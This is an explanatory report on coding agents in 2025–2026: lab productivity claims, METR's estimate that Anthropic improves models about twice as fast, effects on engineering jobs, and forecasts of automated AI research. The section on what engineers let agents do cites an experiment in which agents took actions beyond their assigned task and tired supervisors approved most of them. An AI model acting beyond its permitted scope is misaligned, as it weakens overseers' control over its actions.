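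For these reports, an AI system classified the sessions and estimated how long each task would take a person and whether the agent had succeeded. In September, OpenAI left out sessions with uncertain outcomes, which may be disproportionately open-ended. OpenAI also found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Some of those agents might have succeeded alone if the researcher had waited.

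A success rate of 46% on tasks of two to four hours is much lower than would be expected from METR's horizon of up to 27 hours, probably because researchers' requests are vaguer than METR's tasks. OpenAI nevertheless said in September that it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition sets no minimum success rate and no limit on human direction, so a system can meet it and still fail at many shorter tasks.

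The September report also found that by mid-August, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in the research organisation. Before June, they had worked less than people did. The median researcher used over $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay. The November report put this at $2,400 by October. The spending shows that researchers, or their managers, think agents are worth using. But OpenAI doesn't pay list prices, and the hours and the spending both include any overnight runs that solve nothing.

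One of OpenAI's less formal observations may be better evidence. Fewer researchers were asking for technical help in the company's main support channel. Attendance also fell at several teams' help sessions for experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers had no reason to stop asking colleagues for help just to make agents look good, so agents do seem to have been solving such problems. High-level planning was still only a tiny part of what agents produced.

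### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside check on such reports. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR carried out the assessment. The equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They saw results for unreleased models but did not test them. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

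According to Brinsa, most of the team thought the company's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the multiple were near 1.3 or 3. This range reflects the team's judgement and is not a statistical interval.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On this scale, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how difficulty is distributed among the tasks, and Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well.

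When METR included other companies' models in the analysis, the estimate fell to 1.4. The original estimate may be too high because the scale understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or 1.4 may be too low if other companies tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute (the computing power used to train models) as the explanation. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but called this estimate very uncertain. By that estimate, if the pace has doubled, it would be 1.2 times the old pace without AI. The team thought other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. One researcher told them that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much was due to AI.

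In a comment on the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests another cause for Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025. OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to explain the change. That year, the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Anthropic had no such speed-up at the time, so its later acceleration could have come from the same change in training methods a year later.

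This fits METR's view that other causes mattered in 2025, but it fits less well with the claim that AI explains most of the faster pace in October 2026. A new training method might raise the pace once and leave it there, while AI that helps to build better AI should keep raising it. Public data on the index can't yet distinguish between these explanations, since nostalgebraist finds roughly steady progress both before and after the break.

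METR may have had better evidence, but it says Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, on the grounds that the material could help competitors move faster. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the private version, notes that the reasons for crediting AI are among the missing parts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

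Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement. They have some reason to, since METR published the unwelcome result that AI had slowed developers down in early 2025. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, agreed with many of the conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

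### From more code to faster progress

An AI company could have staff who feel 12 times as productive and engineers who merge 45 times as much code, yet improve its models only twice as fast, because code is only part of a researcher's work and better models depend on more than researchers' work.

A note that METR (2026) published in July deals with the first step. If coding took a share β of a researcher's time before AI, and AI makes coding g times as fast, the researcher's output rises by a factor of:

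U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. When σ is close to 1, the formula becomes U = g^β, and the amount of code also rises by a factor of g. If coding took 30% of the time, eight times as much code would give 8^0.3, or about 1.9, times the output. If coding took 50% of the time, it would give about 2.8 times the output. Neither result changes much if σ is 0.5 or 2 and the amount of code still rises eightfold.

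The note's model and conclusions are Kwa's opinion, and others at METR disagree. One problem is that the formula treats every line of code as equally useful. Kwa argues that if other work were a strict bottleneck and took half of researchers' time, faster coding could at most double the amount of code, because researchers would sensibly move their time to the other work. An eightfold increase therefore means either that the bottleneck isn't strict or that people are producing a lot of code they hardly need.

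According to Cotra's article, a model's capabilities depend on the computing power used to train it and on better algorithms, which get more out of the same computing power. If each contributes half of the progress and only algorithms speed up, algorithmic progress has to become three times as fast to double the overall pace (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). Finding better algorithms takes researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, multiplying only the researchers' work by nine triples the pace of algorithmic progress, because the square root of nine is three.

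The table puts these steps together, assuming that coding took 30% of the time, σ is 1 and computing power grows as before.

| Code | Researchers' output | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.2x | 1.1x | 1.05x |
| 8x | 1.9x | 1.4x | 1.2x |
| 45x | 3.1x | 1.8x | 1.4x |

On these assumptions, twice as much code speeds up progress by only about 5%, and even 45 times as much doesn't double the pace. If METR's estimate is right, agents must also be speeding up work other than coding, or coding must have taken more than 30% of researchers' time, or other causes must account for more of the acceleration than METR thinks. The first explanation is plausible, since OpenAI's agents are best at monitoring training runs. One Anthropic researcher also told METR that people now try many ideas they used to skip because each took a day or two to implement.

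Cotra also accounts for good ideas getting harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and estimates that doubling progress may now require researchers to work about ten times as fast. That is close to the figure of 12 times in the staff polls. The agreement only weakly supports either number, because Cotra's estimate could easily be off by a factor of two and METR considers the polls very loose evidence.

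### What laboratory engineers say about AGI

No AI company seems to have published a poll of when its engineers expect AGI. In its 2025 survey, Anthropic asked its engineers to look only 12 months ahead. The last two questions were about how much of their work would involve Claude by then and how much they could fully delegate.

In the interviews that followed, Anthropic's engineers talked more readily about what would happen than about when. One was optimistic in the short term but thought that in the long term "AI will end up doing everything". Another described "coming to work every day to put myself out of a job". Others expected to manage many copies of Claude or to spend more time reaching agreement with colleagues, and one was generally very optimistic about the profession. Many found it hard to say what their careers would look like in a few years. The interviews took place in August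 2025, before the models that their colleagues later credited with a fourfold gain.

The dates that laboratories do give are mostly company goals or leaders' views. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This is not a date for AGI, because OpenAI expects the system to work under human supervision, and a system that does AI research well could still be unable to do many other jobs. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who works on policy, estimates a chance of about 60% that AI will be able to build its own successor without people before the end of 2028. That is not a date for AGI either, though someone who believed it would probably expect AGI soon after.

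Even a good poll of these engineers would be hard to generalize to the whole profession. People who think AGI is near have more reason to join a company that is trying to build it. If one engineer in ten expected AGI by 2030, and those engineers were five times as likely as others to work at an AI laboratory, they would make up 36% of its engineers before any of them had seen an unreleased model.

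## How roles, skills and jobs have changed

By 2026, engineers who used agents spent more of the day planning, giving instructions and checking, and less typing code. US employment of software engineers overall was still growing by one broad measure, though probably more slowly than it would have without AI. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, which include software development, had fallen well behind employment in less exposed occupations. AI is a plausible cause of that gap, but there are several others, and most of the gap opened before coding agents were common.

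### Planning, limiting and checking agents

Between August and October 2025, Huang and colleagues watched 13 experienced developers use agents for 45 minutes each, and surveyed another 99. The 13 chose their own tasks and talked through what they were doing. The researchers concluded that professionals had not taken up "vibe coding", in which someone tells an agent what they want and accepts the code without reading it.

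The 13 developers gave agents small pieces of work, with a median of about two steps per prompt. Two had written plans of 70 steps or more with an agent's help, but never let it carry out more than six at a time. One developer wanted a program's users to be able to score a highlighted note by pressing a key from 1 to 4. In the prompt, the developer described what the user would see, told the agent to ignore one part of the screen, listed the changes in order with the names of the functions involved, and asked for only step 1.

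The developers checked the code more closely when they knew the subject well. The nine working in their own field reviewed every change. Some then told the agent what to correct, while others edited the code themselves to avoid having to explain everything again later. Three who were working on something unfamiliar did not always read the code, but they tested the program and watched what the agent was doing. Two of them refused to let it install extra software. The remaining developer used the agent to explain some unfamiliar code and made the changes himself. "Professional developers don't vibe" is therefore slightly too strong, because some developers did not always read the code when the work was unfamiliar. People may also check more carefully than usual when a researcher is watching.

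Developers in the survey said which tasks they preferred to do with and without agents. The table shows how many respondents described each kind of task as suitable or unsuitable for an agent.

| Task | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Small or simple tasks | 33 | 1 |
| Following a well-defined plan | 28 | 2 |
| Repetitive tasks | 26 | 0 |
| Writing tests | 19 | 2 |
| Debugging in general | 12 | 8 |
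| High-level planning and design | 13 | 23 |
| Working with existing or old code | 3 | 17 |
| Complex tasks | 3 | 16 |
| Business rules and specialist knowledge | 2 | 15 |
| Replacing human judgement | 0 | 12 |
| High-stakes or private work | 0 | 8 |

Respondents answered in their own words, so the numbers show how many people mentioned a task, not how many would agree if asked about it directly. Huang and colleagues deliberately recruited people who were likely to be keen on AI, which makes the doubts in the lower half of the table more convincing. Agents could suit large tasks too. One of the observed developers had used them to move a project to React, a common library for building web pages, in three days instead of an estimated two weeks. The agents' models had presumably learned from a lot of similar code.

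### What engineers let agents do

Agents can also run commands, open files and contact other computers, so engineers have to decide how much of this to allow. In their 2026 interviews and survey, Salerno and colleagues found that these decisions depend on the risk and scope of an action, whether it fits the task, and where the agent is running. For example, an engineer might readily let an agent that is fixing a failing test delete a disposable copy of a database, but refuse if the same command could reach customers' records. Practitioners were most reluctant to allow access to sensitive data, special system privileges, destructive commands and anything outside the assigned task.

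Practitioners supervise agents by setting limits beforehand, watching them work or reviewing the result. How much they check depends on the importance of the task, their trust in the agent and the time they have. They understand an agent mostly through what they can see, such as changed files and logs, and are less sure what happens to their data.

People may approve an agent's request for permission without considering it. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may be a sign of fatigue. They cite an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Participants explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent was supposed to do. Rules that they wrote in advance stopped even fewer of these actions than reviewing each request did.

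Engineers have kept some of their habits from 2025. In Stack Overflow's April 2026 survey, reviewing everything before an agent changed a file was still the most common way of working, though only about a third of respondents did it. *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026), a survey by the venture capital firm Amplify Partners, found that most teams still required a person to be involved. But among teams that used agents, the share whose agents could write data as well as read it had risen from 52% to 89% in a year. Engineers still decide what to build and answer for the result, but fewer of them seem to approve each step. The tasks they don't give to agents have probably changed too, because the models in the 2025 study were much weaker than those of late 2026.

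### Costs, usage limits and three kinds of engineer

In early 2026, more than 900 subscribers to The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for engineers and their managers, answered a survey about AI tools (Orosz and Nilsson, 2026, *The impact of AI on software engineers in 2026*). About 15% mentioned cost without being asked. Employers typically paid $100–200 a month per engineer, while people whose employers didn't pay spent about $20 or used free versions. About 30% regularly reached their usage limits, sometimes in the middle of a task, and about 20% stayed comfortably below them. Managers could not solve this by training alone, because beginners reached the limits through clumsy prompting and experts through heavy use.

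Many respondents expected prices to rise. One founder calculated that a small task could cost $5 at another provider's usual rates, so 20 such tasks would cost as much as a $100 monthly subscription. European companies were already more reluctant to pay than American ones, and the head of one ten-person start-up questioned a bill of £25 per engineer. Yet Stack Overflow found that the share of people who saw cost as a barrier to using agents fell from 53% in 2025 to 38% in April 2026. The respondents, who read a newsletter about engineering management, may be more concerned about cost because they see more of the bills.

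These budgets are tiny by the standards of an AI laboratory. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI in a day, at least 12 times what these employers paid for a month. The comparison is inexact, because a subscription buys more AI than the same money would at list prices and the figures are months apart, but engineers at the two kinds of company must have very different experiences of what agents can do.

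Orosz and Nilsson divide engineers into three types. "Builders" care about the quality and design of the code. "Shippers" want features in customers' hands quickly. "Coasters" get their work done without much concern for either. Agents help builders most with large, tedious changes and with improvements that nobody had time for. At the software company 37signals, for example, an engineer spent a couple of days using agents to cut the time for the fastest 1% of web requests from four milliseconds to under half a millisecond. The work took 12 pull requests and about 2,500 lines of code, and nobody would have thought it worth doing without agents.

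But builders also spend more time reviewing and repairing colleagues' AI-written code. Shippers were the most enthusiastic group, though they can now build the wrong thing faster and leave more poor code behind. Coasters learn faster with AI but also produce more low-quality code.

The paper concludes that AI amplifies what engineers were already like. Its evidence is respondents' own accounts, so the conclusion is more a useful description than a tested result. Few people would call themselves coasters, so much of the evidence about that group presumably comes from colleagues who have to review their code.

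*AI Tooling for Software Engineers in 2026* (Gergely Orosz, 2026), from the same survey, reports that the heaviest users of agents were staff engineers and above, the most senior people who still work mainly on technical problems, and that leaders were more positive about AI than engineers were. The roles of engineers and managers are becoming more alike, since engineers now divide work among several agents and managers can use agents to write code again.

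### Total employment and job postings

The number of software developers in the United States had already fallen before coding agents arrived. ADP Research, part of the payroll company ADP, found that the country employed fewer developers in January 2024 than six years earlier. Coding agents did not reach the mass market until around the start of 2025.

*Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), cites a study by Federal Reserve economists that uses a broader measure. The economists estimate that employment of coders has kept growing since ChatGPT's release, but by about three percentage points a year less than it would have without AI. If that difference lasted from late 2022 to mid-2026, there would be roughly a tenth fewer of these jobs than without AI, even though the total had risen. The economists define coders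 by their skills, so they include many people with other job titles, but they leave out the self-employed. Some of the shortfall may therefore be employees who started their own companies.

In October 2026, Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reported that US software job listings had risen 15%, led by senior and AI-related roles, while employment of young developers had fallen 20%. The two figures may cover different periods, but both can be true if companies are hiring experienced people and few beginners. *Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do* (Lichtenberg, 2026) also reports, using evidence from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the job market, and the charity Girls Who Code, that postings for beginner developers fell 27% in four years while senior developers' pay jumped. Technology companies were near the end of a hiring boom when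 that period began, so postings would probably have fallen somewhat even without AI.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

Companies can advertise jobs without filling them, and generative AI may encourage them to post more jobs they have little intention of filling. Payroll records show who is employed. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records of between 3.5 and 5 million full-time US employees a month, up to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could do and divides them into five groups. Software developers are in the most exposed group, along with accountants and customer service staff.

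Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81), which is the shortfall the three Stanford economists report.

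Older workers had no comparable shortfall. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%. Across all ages, employment rose by about 6% overall and about 4% in the most exposed group. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large fall in their employment hardly changes the total.

Companies hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, but those already in these jobs did not leave or lose them more often than before. A drop in hiring is easy to miss because a company that takes on five graduates a year instead of ten has no layoffs to announce.

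Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on how people use Claude to separate jobs in which AI mostly carries out tasks from those in which it mostly helps people do them. Employment of young workers fell where AI tended to carry out the tasks, but not where it tended to help. This is their most direct evidence that AI contributed to the fall. It is limited evidence about coding agents in particular, since the main analysis uses data published in March 2025, when such agents were new.

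The timing also makes agents less likely to be the main cause. The shortfall had reached 15% by July 2025, just after agents reached the mass market. It grew by another four percentage points over the next 11 months, slightly slower than its average pace since ChatGPT's release. These figures cover all exposed occupations, so the pattern for developers could differ. Chatbots and autocomplete could have reduced hiring earlier, and companies may have hired fewer beginners because they expected AI to improve.

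The often-quoted 16% shortfall in the November 2025 version (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) comes from a statistical model that adjusts for changes affecting whole firms. The 15% and 19% figures compare employment directly, without that adjustment, so the difference between 16% and 19% does not measure growth in the shortfall.

### Interest rates, over-hiring and other causes

Fortune (2026) reported that critics objected to the study as soon as it first appeared in August 2025. One objection is that US interest rates began rising in March 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Higher rates make it more expensive for companies to borrow and expand, and a company that stops expanding can most easily save money by not hiring beginners.

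The 2026 version tests this and other explanations by comparing occupations that are similar in the relevant respect. The table shows how much employment of workers aged 22 to 25 changed in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth.

| What the comparison adjusts for | Relative change |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points |
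| How often the job allows remote work | −15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points |
| All three | −8 points, not statistically significant |

Adjusting for interest rates makes almost no difference. But the measure of sensitivity to interest rates is based on data from before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may be a poor guide to office work.

Education matters much more. Language models are good at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach, so AI may have caused a fall in jobs for graduates. But graduates could also have struggled for other reasons, such as disrupted studies during the pandemic. The adjustment can't distinguish between these explanations. If the second is right, about half of the difference has nothing to do with AI.

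Over-hiring is the most obvious alternative explanation for software, since many technology companies took on too many people during the pandemic and then cut back. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis without computer occupations, the result barely changed. When they left out technology companies instead, it shrank only slightly. The problem therefore extends well beyond technology. But these tests can't rule out over-hiring as the reason companies hired fewer young developers, because one test excludes developers and the other excludes many of their employers. Nor can they rule out a 2022 tax change that stopped American companies from immediately deducting the cost of developing software.

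Exposed jobs also did unusually well early in the pandemic, so some of the later fall was a return to normal. Young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed, has fallen by about 30 points since its peak in mid-2020. About 13 of those points reversed the earlier boom, and that reversal was complete by late 2022. If over-hiring were the whole explanation, the fall should have stopped then, but it continued for more than three years.

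Other data show the same direction of change but not always the same size. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in ADP's records but only two in a large national survey. In professional, information and financial services, where many developers work, the two sources showed similar gaps of 23 and 21 points.

In their summary of the new version, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the economists say they can't yet tell how much of the gap AI caused. They also warn that the estimates that adjust for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to analytical choices. AI has probably reduced hiring of young workers in exposed jobs to some extent, since no other single explanation fits both the ages and the kinds of work affected. It is unknown how many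 young developers would have jobs without it.

### Block and the decide-execute-deliver argument

In February 2026 Block, the company behind Cash App, announced it would lay off 4,000 people. Its founder, Jack Dorsey, said AI made smaller teams possible and pointed to improvements in the models in late 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt this explanation. Block had more than tripled its staff during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure. Naoko Takeda, a data scientist on the Cash App team who turned down a 75% raise and left, wrote that the company had pushed AI on everyone with "very limited gains in productivity".

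Over-hiring explains why Block had so many people to cut, but better agents may still have affected when it made the cuts or how many people it let go. Takeda's account also comes from only one part of the company. Still, a chief executive has a reason to prefer attributing layoffs to AI over admitting to having hired too many people. In a survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, 59% of US hiring managers admitted to emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it sounded better than financial trouble.

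Snap's chief executive mainly cited AI when the company cut about 1,000 jobs in April, but an activist investor had been demanding savings, and 150 of the jobs were in its augmented reality division. Press reports linked Intuit's 3,000 cuts in May to AI, but its chief executive denied any connection. New York State asks companies that announce mass layoffs whether technology or automation was a reason. By late May 2026 only one, Nespresso, had said yes, for 46 of about 25,000 workers. Companies may under-report, because saying yes brings bad publicity and little benefit.

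Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI hasn't replaced engineers because writing code is only the middle of the job. Before writing code, engineers decide what to build, which requires knowing what users want, what the company can afford and what the law allows. Afterward, they deliver the code, which means testing it, fitting it into existing systems and being accountable when it fails. Both steps require a deep understanding of the software and the business. AI has already made coding much faster, so they think even perfect, instant coding would change little.

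They don't expect deciding to become a smaller part of the job as AI improves. Once AI can make a certain kind of decision, every competitor can use AI to make it cheaply, so people move on to harder decisions that still give a company an advantage. Delivery stays with people partly because today's agents are too unreliable, and partly because law and professional norms can require it. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the heavy lifting.

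Narayanan and Kapoor also expect demand for software to rise as it gets cheaper, perhaps enough to create more engineering jobs. People already use agents to make small programs that were never worth paying for. They expect some engineers to gain and others to lose, with large differences between the two groups.

### The case that engineers will be replaced

The opposing view is that mass layoffs haven't happened because capable agents are so new. The data partly support this. Models that could complete day-long software tasks even half the time appeared only in 2026, and companies need time to reorganise around them.

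Narayanan and Kapoor reply that limits on capability aren't what keep people involved in deciding and delivering. But one of their reasons for human control of delivery is that agents are unreliable, which is a limit on capability. If agents became dependable testers and reviewers, accountability would be the only reason left, and it could take far fewer people. A company might need one person, rather than ten, to answer for a payment system. The comparison to a crane operator is awkward here because a crane lets one person lift what once took a large crew.

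Their claim that coding was never the bottleneck is also less certain than it sounds. They cite a 2019 paper that reports earlier estimates of how much of their time developers spend coding, ranging from 9% to 61%. If coding takes 9% of the time, making it instant would make the whole job only 1.1 times as fast. At 61%, the job would be about 2.6 times as fast, which could easily affect how many people a company needs.

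Whether higher productivity costs jobs then depends on demand. Suppose engineers become A times as productive, the price of software falls in proportion, and demand has a price elasticity of ε, which means that a 1% fall in price raises sales by about ε%. The number of engineers needed then changes by a factor of:

A^(ε − 1)

If engineers produce 30% more, employment rises by 14% when ε is 1.5 and falls by 12% when ε is 0.5. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that demand for software is very elastic, because the amount of software has grown enormously while the number of programmers rose from almost none to millions. This is good evidence about the past, but the new apps of 2025 and 2026 did not increase total use of new apps, which suggests that demand for at least some consumer software is close to its limit. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for apps and expect more growth in software for businesses.

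Expectations about AI can also lead to layoffs before AI can do the work. The essay cites a survey of over 1,000 executives in which 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2% because of AI they had already put to use. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that executives believe misleading stories.

Evidence since June 2026 is mixed. The shortfall among young workers had widened by August, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a Californian study with suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs. But software listings were rising in October, and total employment in exposed occupations had not collapsed. Narayanan and Kapoor's account fits the evidence on total jobs better so far, but it is much weaker as a prediction because it depends on people continuing to do work that agents are getting better at.

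### Juniors, lost practice and pressure from managers

Beginners used to learn by doing small, repetitive tasks for senior colleagues, and developers consider these tasks the most suitable for agents. In *AI's impact on software engineers in 2026* (Gergely Orosz, 2026), the last article on the Pragmatic Engineer survey, an engineering manager at a large American company describes automating any repetitive task that used to go to juniors and offshore contractors. A principal engineer no longer has to write a long document and brief a junior before handing over work. These decisions save time, but the senior engineers of the 2030s will need another way to gain experience.

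Juniors also find agents harder to use well. One in Australia called the tools stressful because checking and redoing the output takes a long time when you can't quickly tell whether it is right. Several managers noticed that juniors ran up some of the highest AI bills. A staff engineer thought that agents make juniors faster without making them senior engineers. In Anthropic's trial, programmers who used AI learned less about an unfamiliar library than those who didn't, which suggests that juniors who hand too much of their work to AI may stay junior for longer.

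In February 2026, Willison quoted the findings of a retreat held by the consultancy Thoughtworks. Its participants were more worried about mid-level engineers than about juniors, because those who joined during the long hiring boom may never have learned the fundamentals. They thought juniors were better with AI tools than senior engineers because juniors had no old habits to unlearn. This was the opinion of a small, invited group, though Microsoft's records also show larger gains from agents among juniors. Juniors may well produce more with an agent while understanding less of their work.

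Some experienced engineers worry about losing their skills. A staff engineer at a company of 10,000 people told the Pragmatic Engineer survey that certain skills might be weakening, and wasn't sure whether they still mattered. An engineering lead at a European company of similar size said that senior colleagues' writing and reasoning had become much worse since they began using AI, and that the company had withdrawn some of its AI tools after costly failures. In *The Next Two Years of Software Engineering*, Osmani advises juniors to turn AI off occasionally and write important algorithms from scratch. Surgeons and pilots also practise rare procedures to maintain their skills, but their employers set aside time for it.

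Agents have affected developers' morale in different ways. Developers in Huang and colleagues' survey, who had an interest in AI, rated their enjoyment of working with agents, compared with working without them, at 5.1 out of 6 on average. Some builders in the Pragmatic Engineer survey described something closer to grief, because they could no longer justify writing code by hand. Willison quotes an "obituary for programming" by Jeremy Scheff, who misses being paid to solve logic puzzles. Supervising agents can also be tiring. Willison, who is generally enthusiastic about them, has described being mentally exhausted by 11 in the morning.

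Managers add to the strain when they measure how much AI people use. Respondents to the Pragmatic Engineer survey described orders from management to adopt AI and targets of 50%, 80% or even 100% for its use in certain tasks. Some managers also treated the expected gains as the new minimum. Statistics on AI use can be wrong even if nobody games them. Orosz (2026), in *What will the Staff Engineer role look like in 2027 and beyond?*, had to correct a report that AI wrote 31% of Uber's code, because a bug had distorted the figure.

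Pressure to produce more also affects how carefully people read each other's work. A lead engineer at a small company used to spend a long time on reviews, studying the design of a change and suggesting how to make it easier to maintain. The engineer now sees little point in doing that for a huge pull request that its author clearly hasn't read.

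## Does progress in coding show that AGI is near?

Some forecasters now expect AI to take over AI research in 2027, largely because coding agents seem to have sped up work at the companies that build them. Progress in coding makes early AGI more likely. How much more likely depends on whether agents would have become this good at coding even if AGI were still decades away, and people who have read the same evidence disagree about that.

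### The argument in four steps

The case for early AGI gets from coding to general ability like this:

1. Agents finish ever longer software tasks. (Measured, mostly on tasks that a program can score.)
2. AI research is largely software work, so agents can do more and more of it. (Partly measured. Laboratories have estimated how much of their research agents do, usually with an AI as the judge.)
3. Automated research speeds up AI progress. (Partly measured. METR has estimated the speed-up so far at one company. That it will continue is an inference.)
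4. Faster progress brings general ability soon. (Inferred.)

The argument works only if all four steps are true. Someone who is 95% sure of the first and 70% sure of each of the others, given the ones before it, should be only about 33% sure of all four. Their estimate of the chance of early AGI could be higher than 33%, because AGI could also arrive early by some other route.

METR's estimate that Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as before is the best evidence for step 3. But Lorica points out that much of that evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. It therefore has the same weakness as the evidence for step 1. METR adds that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. The faster trend appears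 when the data include unreleased models.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) distinguishes two conclusions that people might draw from METR's work. Davidson sees strong new evidence that AI will soon do all the research at AI companies, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until AI far exceeds human ability, which Davidson calls an intelligence explosion.

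Even if AI does all the research, progress could either speed up or slow down. Suppose the first big improvement takes 12 months. If each improvement takes 80% as long as the one before, the times (12 + 9.6 + 7.7 and so on) add up to 60 months, so in theory an unlimited number of improvements would fit into five years. But if good ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, each improvement might take 10% longer than the last, and progress would keep slowing down.

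A shortage of computing power for experiments could also slow progress. Davidson argues that progress has roughly doubled without hitting that limit, which rules out the strongest claims about it, but that the limit could still matter later. Some methods may work only on very large models, so researchers might not find them unless training runs keep getting larger.

People who doubt that AI caused the recent speed-up need another explanation for it. If new training methods were the cause, progress has become easier than most people thought. Davidson points out that this is also a reason to think the feedback from research to better models is strong.

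Step 4 has the least direct evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected about twenty years between AI that reliably completes day-long software tasks and AGI. If they assumed an ordinary pace of progress, and automated research were ten times as fast, the gap would shrink to about two years. People who don't expect such a speed-up have no reason to shorten it by nearly that much.

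### The AI Futures Project's update of 10 November 2026

The AI Futures Project has used this argument to forecast dates. If nobody deliberately slows development by much, Lifland and colleagues expect that a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could replace a company's human researchers, will arrive in 2027, and they give AGI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. In August, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a Superhuman AI Researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

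METR's report on Anthropic was the main reason for the change. METR attributed about 80% of the increase in pace to AI. The forecasters convert this into an AI speed-up of about 1.7 times (2 divided by the 1.2 expected without AI). In their "AI 2027" scenario, AI doesn't have this much effect until five months later. Less than three months before the update, the chance of a speed-up this large by November was less than 4% under their own model, even on Kokotajlo's assumptions.

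They used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher will arrive.

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| The group's own model, adjusted to fit METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent trend in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's usefulness for each point gained on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
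| Extending people's own reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

The February date comes from trying many combinations of assumptions in the model and keeping only those in which AI speeds up progress by 1.7 times in November 2026. The date is later if the assumptions must also give a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May. The other four methods extend trends and mostly leave out further acceleration from automation. A simple model of Davidson's also gives 2027, but only if AI research can keep accelerating through better software alone, which is disputed.

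These dates all fall within about a year and a half of each other, but they are not independent, because several of the methods use data from Anthropic or reports from people who work with AI. If Anthropic is unusual, or its ratings are too generous, several of the dates would move later.

The result also depends heavily on METR's central estimate. With METR's lower figure of 1.4, which includes other companies' models, the same calculation gives an AI speed-up of only about 1.3 times. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so if the lower figure is right, the November news was hardly a surprise.

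A very surprising measurement is also more likely than usual to be wrong. Suppose a forecaster gave a 1.7-fold speed-up a 4% chance, and METR's method would produce that result 80% of the time if the speed-up were real and 10% of the time if it weren't. After seeing the result, the forecaster should raise the chance to 25% (0.04 × 0.8 / (0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.1)). The AI Futures Project had other evidence, and it now thinks the model behind the 4% was wrong. Even so, a forecast based on 1.7 alone leaves out the chance that the measurement is wrong.

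Lifland and colleagues say they published quickly because the topic was urgent. They think the modelling may contain errors, but none that undermine the main conclusions. They could not determine why their earlier model's forecast was wrong.

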